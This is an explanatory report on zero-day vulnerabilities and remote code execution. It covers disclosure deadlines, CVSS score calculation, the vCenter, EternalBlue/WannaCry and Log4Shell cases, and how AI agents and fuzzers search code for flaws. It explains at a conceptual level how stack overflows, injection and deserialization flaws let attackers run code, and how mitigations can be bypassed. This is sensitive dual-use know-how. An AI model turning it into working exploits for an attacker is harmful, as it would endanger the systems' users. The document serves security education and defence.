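# Zero-day vulnerabilities and remote code execution, and how AI agents find them

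## What a zero-day vulnerability is

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in software that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix for it. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to prepare. Installing updates promptly is usually good advice, but it doesn't protect against a zero-day because no update fixes the flaw yet. The worst of these flaws allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's computer over a network.

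People have long found such flaws by reading code or by using fuzzers, which run a program on vast numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. AI agents (language models that work towards a goal in a loop, using tools such as a code reader and a debugger) now find them too. Google's agent Big Sleep reported zero-days in real software as early as 2024, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed. Spies hoard flaws, and researchers give software makers months to repair them. Both practices are older than AI agents, and they make sense only if two parties seldom find the same flaw.

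### Flaw, exploit, attack

A bug is a mistake that makes a program do something its makers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do what the software should forbid. Suppose many hotels run the same booking program on their websites. If it prints arrival dates in the American order for a British hotel, that is a bug, but it puts nobody in danger. If the program checks that a visitor has logged in before it shows a booking, but never checks that the booking belongs to that visitor, any guest can read any other guest's passport number, which makes the mistake a vulnerability. Virtually all software has bugs, but only some of them are vulnerabilities, and some vulnerabilities turn out to be of no use to an attacker.

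An exploit is an input or a program that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants. Here it might be a short script that collects other people's bookings. Running the script against an actual hotel is an attack. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. In this case, the maker's patch would add the missing check.

"Zero-day" can describe a flaw, an exploit or an attack, and people sometimes confuse the three. The missing check is a zero-day vulnerability until a patch exists. A script that exploits it during that time is a zero-day exploit, and running the script against a hotel is a zero-day attack. If a flaw sits in a program unnoticed, as it can for ten years, there is no exploit or attack. Once the maker releases a patch, the flaw becomes an n-day, where n is the number of days since the release. Installing the patch removes the flaw, but hotels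 that haven't installed it are still vulnerable. Most attacks probably use these older, publicly known flaws.

Specialists also differ over when a flaw stops being a zero-day. For some, it stops when the maker learns of it. For others, it remains a zero-day until a patch is out, even if the maker has known about it for two months. The second is the better working definition because it reflects what users can do about the problem. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, uses a narrower definition that includes only flaws someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public. It counted 90 zero-days for 2025. That figure can't be compared with an AI developer's claim that its model has found thousands of unknown flaws, because the developer's count doesn't require that anyone has exploited them.

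The term "zero-day" originally referred to the number of days since a program's public release. Zero-day software was software that someone had copied before its release by breaking into the developer's computer. People later applied the term to the flaws that made such break-ins possible, and then to the number of days the maker has had to repair them.

### The life of one flaw

Organisations use VMware vCenter Server to manage their virtual machines, the simulated computers that share their physical servers. In November 2026 Broadcom, which makes vCenter, fixed a flaw in it (CVE-2026-123890) that attackers had been using for more than two months. The flaw's history includes most of the stages that a flaw can pass through.

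A flaw enters a program when someone writes or changes code. The vCenter flaw was in the directory service that stores identities for single sign-on, and it let anyone who could reach the server over a network get an administrator's session without a password. It affected versions 7.0 to 9.1, which suggests that it had been in the product for several generations.

Somebody then discovers the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (2026), the first party known to have had it was Armory Castle, an espionage group with suspected links to China. The group's tool for exploiting the flaw, which investigators call BONESAW, has a build date of 13 July, though whoever compiled it could have changed that date. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, says it has evidence that the group knew of the flaw before 29 July, when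 Broadcom disclosed a different vCenter flaw with a similar effect.

Someone who discovers a flaw can report it or keep it secret, and Armory Castle kept its discovery secret. In early September it ran BONESAW inside an organisation it had already entered through another zero-day, in the remote-access product BeyondTrust Remote Support. The vCenter server there had the July patch, but this did not protect it because the patch fixed the other vCenter flaw. The intruders created an administrator account and copied the directory database, which holds the key that vCenter uses to sign login tokens. With that key they could impersonate any user.

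Broadcom credits Mandiant with discovering the flaw, apparently while investigating these break-ins. Secret zero-days are often discovered this way, because using them leaves traces. Broadcom published fixed versions on 19 November, about eleven weeks after the first known attack and 129 days after the date stamped on the tool. It offered no workaround for customers who could not update. Security fixes can also be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

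The public CVE record appeared with the fix. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that lists each disclosed flaw with a short description and a number made up of a year and a serial. The maker, administrators and journalists can use the number to identify the same flaw, which matters when three flaws in the same component have nearly the same description, as they did in vCenter by the end of November. The record usually includes a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 computed from how an attacker reaches the flaw and what the flaw then allows. CVE-2026-123890 scored 9.8.

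A high score does not mean that anyone is exploiting the flaw. Broadcom's advisory did not mention attacks, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026) reported them the same day. On 20 November the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its separate list of vulnerabilities under attack, as Mynavi News' *VMware vCenter Serverに深刻な脆弱性、9月から悪用 IPAが注意喚起* (2026) reported. The CVE catalogue is also a poor guide to how many zero-days exist, because those that people keep secret have no public record.

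The last stage is installation. The time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given machine is called the patch gap. According to work that Lbath and colleagues cite, companies sometimes need more than six months to install a fix for client software on 90% of machines. vCenter owners still on version 7.0 needed an extended support contract to get the fix. Those on 9.0 and 9.1 who had patched immediately had to patch again five days later, when Broadcom fixed a third login bypass, according to iTnews' *VMware fixes third vCenter auth bypass days after patching exploited flaw* (2026). Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so an administrator account that Armory Castle created in September would keep working until someone found and deleted it.

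### Who looks for zero-days, and what they pay

Software makers search their own code, and many also offer bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report a flaw privately. Some independent researchers live off bounties, while others want recognition or enjoy the puzzle. Google employs a team, Project Zero, that looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as its own. All of these people report what they find, but some researchers have received cease-and-desist letters for reporting a flaw, even when they did it for free.

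Intelligence agencies, by contrast, want flaws they can use to get into an adversary's computers. That access lasts only until the software's supplier fixes the flaw, so an agency that reports a flaw protects its own citizens but gives up the access. In 2017 the United States published a charter for the process its agencies use to weigh that protection against the access for each flaw. An exploit that an agency keeps may also be stolen. From 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits that had reportedly come from the US National Security Agency. Attackers later used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which did damage around the world.

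Exploits can pass from finders to governments through brokers, who buy and resell them, or through commercial surveillance vendors, who build them into spyware and sell it. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to surveillance vendors and their customers than to state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began tracking. They attributed nine to financially motivated criminals. These figures cover only attacks that someone detected and could attribute. Criminals more often use flaws that already have a patch, because these flaws cost less and still work on many machines.

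Prices for zero-days are hard to find because buyers and sellers prefer to keep them secret. Up to 2014, bounties from software makers averaged less than $10,000, with special offers of up to $100,000, while black-market prices were ten to a hundred times higher. In 2015 the broker Zerodium said it had paid $1 million for an exploit against Apple's iOS 9, though many people doubted this. Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022) studied the maximum prices quoted by a single broker and found that they rose by 44% a year. Prices were highest for remote exploits that need no click from the victim, and much lower for those that need access to the device. Few sellers seem to have become rich this way. By one estimate, 400 to 1,500 people sold to that broker and made roughly $5,500 to $20,800 a year each.

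Clubic's *VMware : une faille critique exploitée depuis septembre* relays a report that, after Broadcom patched the vCenter flaw, someone using the name Matilda asked $30,000 on an underground forum for a program that supposedly exploits it. The program is unverified, and a buyer could use it only against servers whose owners have not yet installed the patch.

Buyers of zero-day exploits protect themselves against the flaw being patched. The researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich studied the purchases of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware firm, after its e-mails leaked in 2015. Buyers tested an exploit on delivery and then commonly paid in instalments, which stopped if the software's maker patched the flaw. The seller therefore carried part of the risk that someone else would find the flaw.

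### The bet against rediscovery

That risk used to be small, at least according to the available measurements. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, a figure that Lbath and colleagues still cite. The vCenter attacks were shorter than that, but attacks on a flaw in Dell's RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines lasted longer. *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, 2026) reported in February 2026 that attackers had been using the flaw since at least mid-2024.

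*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, analyzes data on a stockpile of secret zero-days. An exploit stayed usable for 6.9 years on average, but only 1.4 years if the holder had bought it from a third party. In a given year, other people discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. Another study estimated a higher yearly rate of rediscovery, between 10.8% and 21.9%, so the RAND figure is best treated as a low estimate.

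If the yearly rediscovery rate *r* stays constant, the chance that nobody else has found a flaw after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 5.7%, about two thirds of a stockpile would still be known only to its owner after 6.9 years. An agency could therefore tell itself that keeping a flaw secret did its own country little harm, because others were unlikely to find it.

Researchers who report flaws rely on the same number. Their practice is coordinated disclosure: the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the details only after a fix is out or a deadline, commonly 90 days, has passed. Publishing at once would arm attackers while users had no defence, and never publishing would leave the maker little reason to hurry. The deadline seems to have worked as pressure. Some makers took six months or more to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2014, whereas by 2020 they fixed 97.7% of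 them within 90 days, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s Project Zero trialing full 90 days before disclosing vulnerabilities* (2020). (That is Google's own tally, and makers may have become faster for other reasons too.)

But during those 90 days users are exposed to a flaw they don't know about, and waiting is defensible only if attackers don't know about it either. At RAND's rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is about 1.4%. Even at a rate of 21.9% a year, it is about 6%. Waiting is harder to defend once attackers are using a flaw, so Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows seven days in that case instead of 90.

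In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would cut its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, partly because language models make it likelier that several parties, some of them malicious, will discover the same flaw. Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's reasoning, as quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, is that a bug within reach of one model is increasingly within reach of another. To illustrate with an invented rate, if outsiders rediscovered half of all secret flaws within a year, the risk of rediscovery would be about 16% during a 90-day wait and about 5.5% during a 30-day wait.

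The 50% figure is not a measurement. Anthropic says that it sees more rediscovery than before, and Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that duplicate reports in Google's bounty programme have risen to 15 times the 2023 level. But that number would rise with the number of people submitting reports, even if flaws were no easier to find. The third vCenter flaw is also suggestive, because Broadcom credited four separate parties with reporting it, but the July disclosure had already shown researchers which component to examine. None of this evidence gives a yearly rate that can be compared with RAND's 5.7%.

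If the rediscovery rate has risen a great deal, that is a bigger problem for agencies that stockpile flaws than for disclosure deadlines. Software makers and researchers can shorten a 90-day window, but an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret for years can't make a similar adjustment. At the hypothetical rate of 50% a year, only a quarter of its flaws would still be unknown to others after two years. The agency would then give up less by reporting flaws than it used to, since others would soon find most of them anyway. It would also have a reason to use them sooner.

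## How a message over a network can run a stranger's code

A server has to process data from strangers. The hotel booking program accepts a name, two dates and perhaps a photograph of a passport from anyone who opens the website. This is harmless as long as the program only compares the dates, stores the name and prints it on a confirmation. Remote code execution (RCE) occurs when data from a stranger controls which instructions the machine carries out.

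Computers don't automatically keep data and instructions apart. Both are stored as numbers in the same memory, and a command to the operating system is text, just as a surname is. Programmers have to keep the two separate themselves, and most RCE flaws come from four kinds of mistakes in doing so: memory corruption, injection, unsafe reconstruction of stored objects, and logic errors that expose a powerful function.

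### Memory corruption

A program written in C or C++ sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a piece of data. If the data is too long, the program will write past the end of that space unless the programmer has added a check. Suppose the booking program sets aside 16 bytes for a reservation code, one byte per character. The hotel's codes have ten characters, so 16 bytes seemed like enough. The program copies the code out of the incoming message without checking its length, and someone sends a 40-byte code. The first 16 bytes fill the space, and the remaining 24 overwrite the memory next to it.

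While a program runs one of its routines, such as looking up a reservation, it keeps that routine's data in a region of memory called the stack. The same region holds the return address, which is the location of the instruction where the program should continue once the lookup is finished. On a 64-bit machine this address takes up eight bytes. In a simplified layout, the 40 bytes would land like this:

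| Bytes of the message | What they overwrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | The space for the reservation code | None, since this is where they belong |
| 17–24 | The room rate | The guest sees a wrong price |
| 25–32 | A value for locating the calling routine's data | The program may lose track of that data |
| 33–40 | The return address | The program continues wherever these bytes point |

If the 40 bytes are random, the last eight almost certainly point to a place with no usable instructions, and the program crashes. Fuzzers watch for such crashes. But a sender who chooses those eight bytes can choose where the program continues. In the oldest and simplest form of the attack, the message also contained the sender's instructions, and the new return address pointed back into the message. The machine then ran those instructions with all the permissions of the booking program.

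A patch for this flaw could be a single line that rejects codes longer than 16 characters. Languages such as Java and Python make this check automatically, but operating systems, browsers and much network software still contain decades-old C and C++ code.

Memory corruption takes other forms too. A program may keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, when other data may already be stored there. It may also read past the end of a space instead of writing past it, and so send a stranger whatever data is there. Such a read runs no code, but it can reveal memory addresses that attackers often need.

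### Routes that leave memory intact

Programs do much of their work by writing commands for other programs. To shrink a passport photo, the booking site might write an operating-system command that contains the name of an image tool and the photo's file name. If the site pastes in the visitor's file name unchanged, punctuation in the name can end it early, and the operating system will treat the rest as another command. This is called injection. Injection into an operating-system command leads directly to RCE. Injection into a database query usually lets the attacker read or change data, and it leads to RCE only if the database can start other programs. Programmers can prevent injection by passing the command and the data separately, so that nothing interprets a file name as a command.

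A program can run a stranger's code when it rebuilds stored objects unsafely, a flaw called insecure deserialization. Inside a running program, a booking is an object, a bundle of data (guest, room, dates) together with the code that handles it. To save the booking or send it elsewhere, the program converts it to a string of bytes, from which it can later be rebuilt. Some formats let those bytes specify which type of object to build, and building certain types runs code. A program that rebuilds objects from a stranger's bytes in such a format therefore lets the stranger choose among all the types it contains. Each type may be harmless in its intended use, but a combination of them can run an operating system command. It is safer to use a format that carries only plain values, or to accept only a short list of types.

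Some functions are meant to run code. An administrator of the booking program might install a plug-in or schedule a maintenance script, and the program should first check for an administrator's login. If a programmer forgets that check on one of several paths to the function, a stranger can use it as an administrator would. The same kind of mistake exposed the passport numbers, but this function can run code. A login bypass like the one in vCenter can be nearly as serious as RCE because administrators can do so much with such a product.

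### What the standard protections block

For more than twenty years, developers of operating systems and compilers have been making memory corruption harder to exploit. One measure is non-executable memory. The operating system marks the regions that hold data, and the processor stops any program that tries to run instructions from them. This defeats the simple attack on the booking program, since the sender's instructions arrive as data. An attacker can still change the return address to point at code the program already contains. Attackers have learned to chain together small fragments of that code to do things its developers never intended.

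Randomised memory layout makes that harder. Each time a program starts, the operating system places its parts at different addresses, so an attacker who wants to redirect it has to guess where the useful code is. If there were, say, 65,536 equally likely positions, a guess would almost always be wrong, and a wrong guess would usually crash the program. The protection weakens if the server restarts after every crash and lets the attacker keep guessing. It can fail altogether if another flaw reveals an address, which is why an attacker may need one flaw that leaks memory and another that overwrites it. Many compilers also make the program place a secret random value between a routine's data and its return address, and check that value before the routine returns. The 40-byte message would have overwritten the value before reaching the return address, so the program would have shut itself down.

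A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced from outside a program, on which files the program can open and what else it can do. It doesn't stop an attacker from taking over the program, but it restricts what they can do afterward. Browsers process web pages inside sandboxes, so an attacker who takes over that part of a browser still can't read the user's documents without another flaw that lets them out of the sandbox.

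The memory protections don't stop attacks that use injection, unsafe reconstruction or a missing login check, because the program is running its own code at the right addresses and the flaw is in what that code was written to do. Sandboxes still help because they limit the damage however the attacker got in.

### What makes one RCE flaw worse than another

A flaw is much more dangerous if an attacker can use it without logging in, because anyone who can reach the server can then attack it. Requiring a login is a weak barrier on a website where anyone can register, and attackers also steal passwords. Some flaws work only if a user does something, such as opening a document, so an attacker has to persuade people one by one, and some won't do it.

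An attacker who takes over a program at first has only that program's rights. A careful administrator runs a hotel's booking program under an account that can read and change bookings but can't install software or read other programs' files. An attacker who takes over the booking program can steal the bookings, but needs fuller rights to switch off the security software or stay on the machine after the hotel repairs its website. Attackers therefore often follow remote code execution with privilege escalation, in which they gain fuller rights, usually through a second flaw in the operating system. That second flaw may look minor by itself, since only someone already on the machine can use it. If the first program was already running with full rights, the attacker doesn't need a second flaw.

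The danger also depends on how many machines are exposed. A flaw in a hotel's home-made website endangers only that hotel, while a flaw in Windows or in a component that thousands of products share can endanger computers across much of the world. But many vulnerable machines are behind firewalls, so strangers on the internet can't reach them directly.

The most dangerous flaws allow an attack to spread by itself. If an exploit needs neither a login nor a user's help, an attacker can build it into a worm, a program that takes over one machine and then uses that machine to attack others. For example, if the number of infected machines doubled every hour, a worm that started on one machine would be on 131,072 after 17 hours, too fast for administrators who install patches once a month.

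### Computing a CVSS score

CVSS scores measure some of these differences. FIRST, the US-based non-profit that owns the system, published version 3.1 in 2019. Most of the scores in this report use version 3. The base score combines eight ratings. Four describe how an attacker reaches and uses the flaw, and three describe the effect on confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system still works). The eighth, called scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary, such as the edge of a sandbox.

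The example here is a flaw that a stranger can exploit over a network, without a login or any help from a user, to take complete control of the vulnerable software. FIRST assigns these weights:

| Rating | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker can strike from) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (how far success depends on conditions the attacker can't control) | Low | 0.77 |
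| Privileges required (the rights an attacker must already have) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (the help an attacker needs from a user) | None | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality impact | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity impact | High | 0.56 |
| Availability impact | High | 0.56 |

Scope is unchanged in this example. It has no weight but determines which version of the formula applies. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the US government's copy of the formulas, also lists the constants below.

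Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Base score = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, which rounds up to **9.8**

CVSS always rounds the score up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. If the attacker has to work from the machine itself instead of over a network, the attack vector becomes "local", with a weight of 0.55, and the other metrics stay the same.

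Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.515

Base score = 5.873 + 2.515 = 8.388, which rounds up to **8.4**

That moves the flaw from the "critical" band, which starts at 9.0, down to "high". The 9.8 flaw would score 8.8 if the attacker needed an ordinary user account. It would also score 8.8 if they needed no account but a user had to do something, because the two requirements have the same weight. A privilege escalation flaw that needs local access and an ordinary account, and then gives full control, scores 7.8. An attacker who combines it with an RCE flaw can do more than either score indicates.

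The formula is less exact than it looks. FIRST's working group first sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its results matched those bands to within half a point. A difference between 9.8 and 9.4 therefore means very little. Version 4, published in 2023, replaces the formula with a lookup table based on experts' rankings.

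The base score also leaves out much of what makes a flaw dangerous in practice, such as how many machines are exposed and whether a worm could spread through it. FIRST provides optional adjustments for whether exploit code and a fix exist, but publishers usually give only the base score. The adjustments are also small. With an official fix and no known exploit code, the 9.8 flaw would still score 8.5.

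Administrators nevertheless use the scores to decide what to patch first, but the evidence suggests this works poorly. Wixey's *Prioritizing patching*, an explainer from the security firm Sophos, cites research in which only 2% to 5% of published vulnerabilities were ever seen under attack. It also cites a study of more than 28,000 vulnerabilities in which those with a score of 10 were less likely to have exploits than those with a score of 8 or 9. This may be partly because attackers care how widely a product is used, which the base score doesn't measure.

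### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue, one of the exploits the Shadow Brokers published, uses a memory corruption flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An attacker could trigger the flaw by sending a specially crafted message, according to Microsoft (2017). The attacker's code then ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the attacker didn't need privilege escalation.

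Microsoft released a patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017, before the Shadow Brokers published the tool, as Rapid7 (2017) noted. On 12 May, 59 days later, somebody released WannaCry. This was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, in this case $300 in bitcoin. Ransomware had usually depended on people opening something malicious. WannaCry's makers added the EternalBlue exploit, which let the program spread by itself from machine to machine, inside local networks and across the internet.

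The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, it disrupted work at at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not counted as infected but still had disruption, some because they had shut down their e-mail and other systems as a precaution. Staff had to use pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices, and five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

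NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated the total at 19,494 by assuming the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. Nobody counted the cancelled GP appointments or the diverted ambulances, and the health department did not know how much the disruption had cost.

A "kill-switch" in WannaCry limited the damage. Before doing anything else, the worm tried to contact a particular web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher activated the kill-switch on the evening of 12 May, and machines infected after that were not locked. The attackers' own design made this possible, so defenders can't count on another worm having a kill-switch.

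A patch had been available to most of the victims for two months. All the infected NHS organisations had Windows systems that were either unpatched or no longer supported, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April, but it had no power to make anyone act on them. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The National Audit Office pointed out that even organisations that hadn't patched could have protected themselves by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly.

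Owners of Windows XP and other outdated versions had no fix to install when the attack began, because Microsoft had stopped supporting those versions. Microsoft released a fix for them during the attack, which SecurityWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Exploits Windows SMB Vulnerability* called a "highly unusual step". WannaCry was therefore an n-day attack on most of its victims, but closer to a zero-day attack on those with unsupported versions.

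EternalBlue's flaw has a lower CVSS score than this history might suggest. INCIBE's *CVE-2017-0144* (2017), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 8.8, which is below the critical band. Aqua Security's *CVE-2017-0144* (2017) lists the full set of ratings, which match the 9.8 example except that they assume the attacker needs an ordinary user account. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account, in which a crafted message is enough. Without it, the score would be 9.8. An administrator who patched only critical flaws would patch this one at 9.8 but not at 8.8, though the score has no bearing on how fast WannaCry could spread.

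### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to log their activity. Log4j could replace certain expressions in a log entry with information it looked up elsewhere, and in 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a contribution that extended these lookups to directory services, including ones on other machines. Programs often log what strangers send them, such as the user name from a failed login. A stranger could therefore get a lookup expression into the log, and Log4j would contact a machine the stranger chose and could then run code from it. The flaw combined injection with a function far too powerful to expose to strangers. Because it involved no memory corruption, the usual memory protections did not stop it.

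Log4j's developers had put the feature through their standard process, and it remained in the software for eight years before anyone reported the danger. By then programmers had built Log4j into thousands of other software packages, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government had set up to study major incidents. The flaw affected virtually every organisation with a network. Many didn't know they were using Log4j, because it was inside products they had bought from others, and no list of those products existed.

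An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j. Someone else disclosed it publicly while Apache was still working on a fix, so Log4Shell was a zero-day when potential attackers learned of it. Even after Apache released a new version, administrators had to find every copy of Log4j and, in many cases, wait for another company to update the product that contained it. Researchers soon found further flaws in Log4j, which led to more updates and more confusion. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly a year's work for 16 people.

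By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used Log4Shell. Somewhat to its surprise, it also concluded that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The evidence for this was weak, since many organisations didn't record such attacks and reporting them was largely voluntary. If the conclusion is right, part of the reason may be that Log4j was built into so many different products. An attacker had to find out how to get text into the log of each one, whereas EternalBlue worked much the same way on many Windows machines. The same variety makes Log4Shell hard to eliminate, and the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

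## How an AI agent finds flaws that people and fuzzers missed

Log4j's source code is public, so for eight years anyone could have read the feature that caused the Log4Shell vulnerability. A tool that detects crashes would probably have missed it, because the program did what its developers had written it to do and didn't crash. Flaws that go unnoticed this long tend to be ones the usual search methods are bad at finding, and AI agents are useful mainly because they have different weaknesses.

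### What the older methods miss

A person reading code can in principle find any kind of flaw, because they can compare what the program does with what it is supposed to do. But reading is slow and large programs have millions of lines, so reviewers concentrate on the parts that look risky. They also skip code they assume someone else has checked, so a file goes unchecked if every reviewer assumes this about it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own model, describes the assumption as "obviously someone would have checked that before".

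A static analyser is a program that examines source code without running it. The simplest ones search for risky patterns, such as calls to functions that copy data. *A Comprehensive Study of the Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that such patterns are not enough to identify a buffer overflow like the one that the 40-byte reservation code caused. Copying a reservation code is dangerous only if the program hasn't already rejected codes that are too long, and that check might be in another file. Better analysers trace data from the places where strangers can supply it to the places where it could do harm. They still only approximate what the program would do, so many of their warnings are false and somebody has to sort through them. They also depend on rules that people wrote in advance. The rule that guests may see only their own bookings is specific to the booking program,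 so a general-purpose analyser won't detect that the check is missing.

Fuzzers can find a flaw without a theory about where it is. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2025 the service had helped developers fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs. Fuzzers seem best at catching new mistakes. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a study in which 77% of the bugs came from recent code changes.

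Blind fuzzing is unlikely to find a flaw that only a narrow set of inputs can reach. Suppose the booking program has a flaw that is reached only by inputs starting with one particular four-byte value. Four bytes can hold 256⁴ = 4,294,967,296 different values, so each random input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of reaching the flaw. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would need about 50 days on average. If the input had to contain two such values, it would need about 585 million years.

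Modern fuzzers avoid most of this waste by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep inputs that reach new code and change them further. If the booking program checks the four bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can keep each correct byte and look for the next, which takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts instead of 4.3 billion. If the program compares all four bytes at once, the fuzzer can't find them one by one, but some fuzzers can record the value the program compared the input with and copy it into the next input. A fixed four-byte value is therefore no longer much of an obstacle.

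A more ordinary problem is code that the fuzzer never reaches. Somebody has to write a small program to feed inputs to each part of the software, and many projects have too few of these programs. GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GStreamer had two of these programs, which together reached about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139. The same researcher also found a critical flaw in a library that OSS-Fuzz did not test at all, even though a document viewer included by default in Ubuntu relied on it.

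A fuzzer can reach flawed code without triggering the flaw. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a web server function 1,910 times without a crash. The function divides by a number that becomes zero if one field in the request is exactly 4,312. The program never compares the field with 4,312, so the fuzzer has no comparison to copy the value from. Some fuzzers can also track the values used in divisions, but tracking every value in a large program would create far too many cases, so people have to choose which values to track.

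Other flaws depend on several steps happening in a certain order, and fuzzers usually record which code ran but not the order. Some flaws need a very large input or a lot of time. One in the library libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes, while a common fuzzer limits inputs to one megabyte. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers typically allow each input between one and ten milliseconds. The flaws that fuzzers miss can be dangerous. Attackers exploited one that Google's fuzzers had not caught in libwebp, an image library used in Chrome and Safari, according to SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*.

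Fuzzers are weakest at finding flaws that break an assumption about what the program is for. For example, a booking program that shows one guest another guest's passport number still returns a normal page and doesn't crash. A tool could recognise the mistake only if it had some idea of who should be allowed to see what. Human reviewers can judge this, but they don't have time to check every function.

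### The search loop

A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns an answer. An agent observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and checks.

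In early 2026, Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program, and pause it with a debugger to inspect its memory.

In the hotel booking program, an agent might first score each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. It would give a list of room names a 1 and the file that processes messages from the internet a 5, so it would start with that file. There it would read the routine that copies the reservation code into a 16-byte space and hypothesize that a longer code will overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

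To test this, the agent builds the program with a memory checker, a tool that stops the program when it writes outside its allotted space. It then enters a 40-character code in the website's booking form, but the checker doesn't stop the program. The agent pauses the program in the debugger and finds that the form shortens all input to 16 characters. It revises the hypothesis and looks for other parts of the program that use the same routine. It finds that bookings from travel agencies reach the routine by a different path, which doesn't shorten the input. The agent sends a long code that way, the checker stops the program, and the agent writes a report with the input, the location and the cause.

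A fuzzer also uses feedback, but that feedback mostly shows whether an input reached new code. The agent in this example used the failed test to work out why the long code had been harmless and where it might do harm. Each of the agent's attempts is far slower and more expensive than a fuzzer's, so the ranking at the start matters.

Carlini and colleagues ran many agents at once, each starting from a different file, so that they wouldn't all report the same flaw. A final agent then removed reports that were technically correct but trivial. DeepSec, an open-source harness from Vercel Labs, instead picks out suspicious files with quick text searches before any model reads them.

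### Other places to start

An agent can also start from a flaw that somebody has already fixed and look for similar ones. If the hotel's developers forgot to check who owns a booking, they may also have forgotten to check who owns an invoice. Attackers often search this way. Google Project Zero (2024) argued that this method suited the language models of the time better than an open-ended search, because it gave them a concrete theory to start from.

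A model can help a fuzzer by writing the small programs that feed inputs to untested code, or by suggesting unusual but valid inputs. The fuzzer then makes thousands of attempts a second. GitHub has published a workflow for AI-assisted fuzzing. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) cites a decades-old bug in OpenSSL that was found by fuzzing with the help of a language model. It also describes a system in which a model identifies which functions accept data from untrusted sources and which could do harm, then passes this to a static analyser that traces the paths between them.

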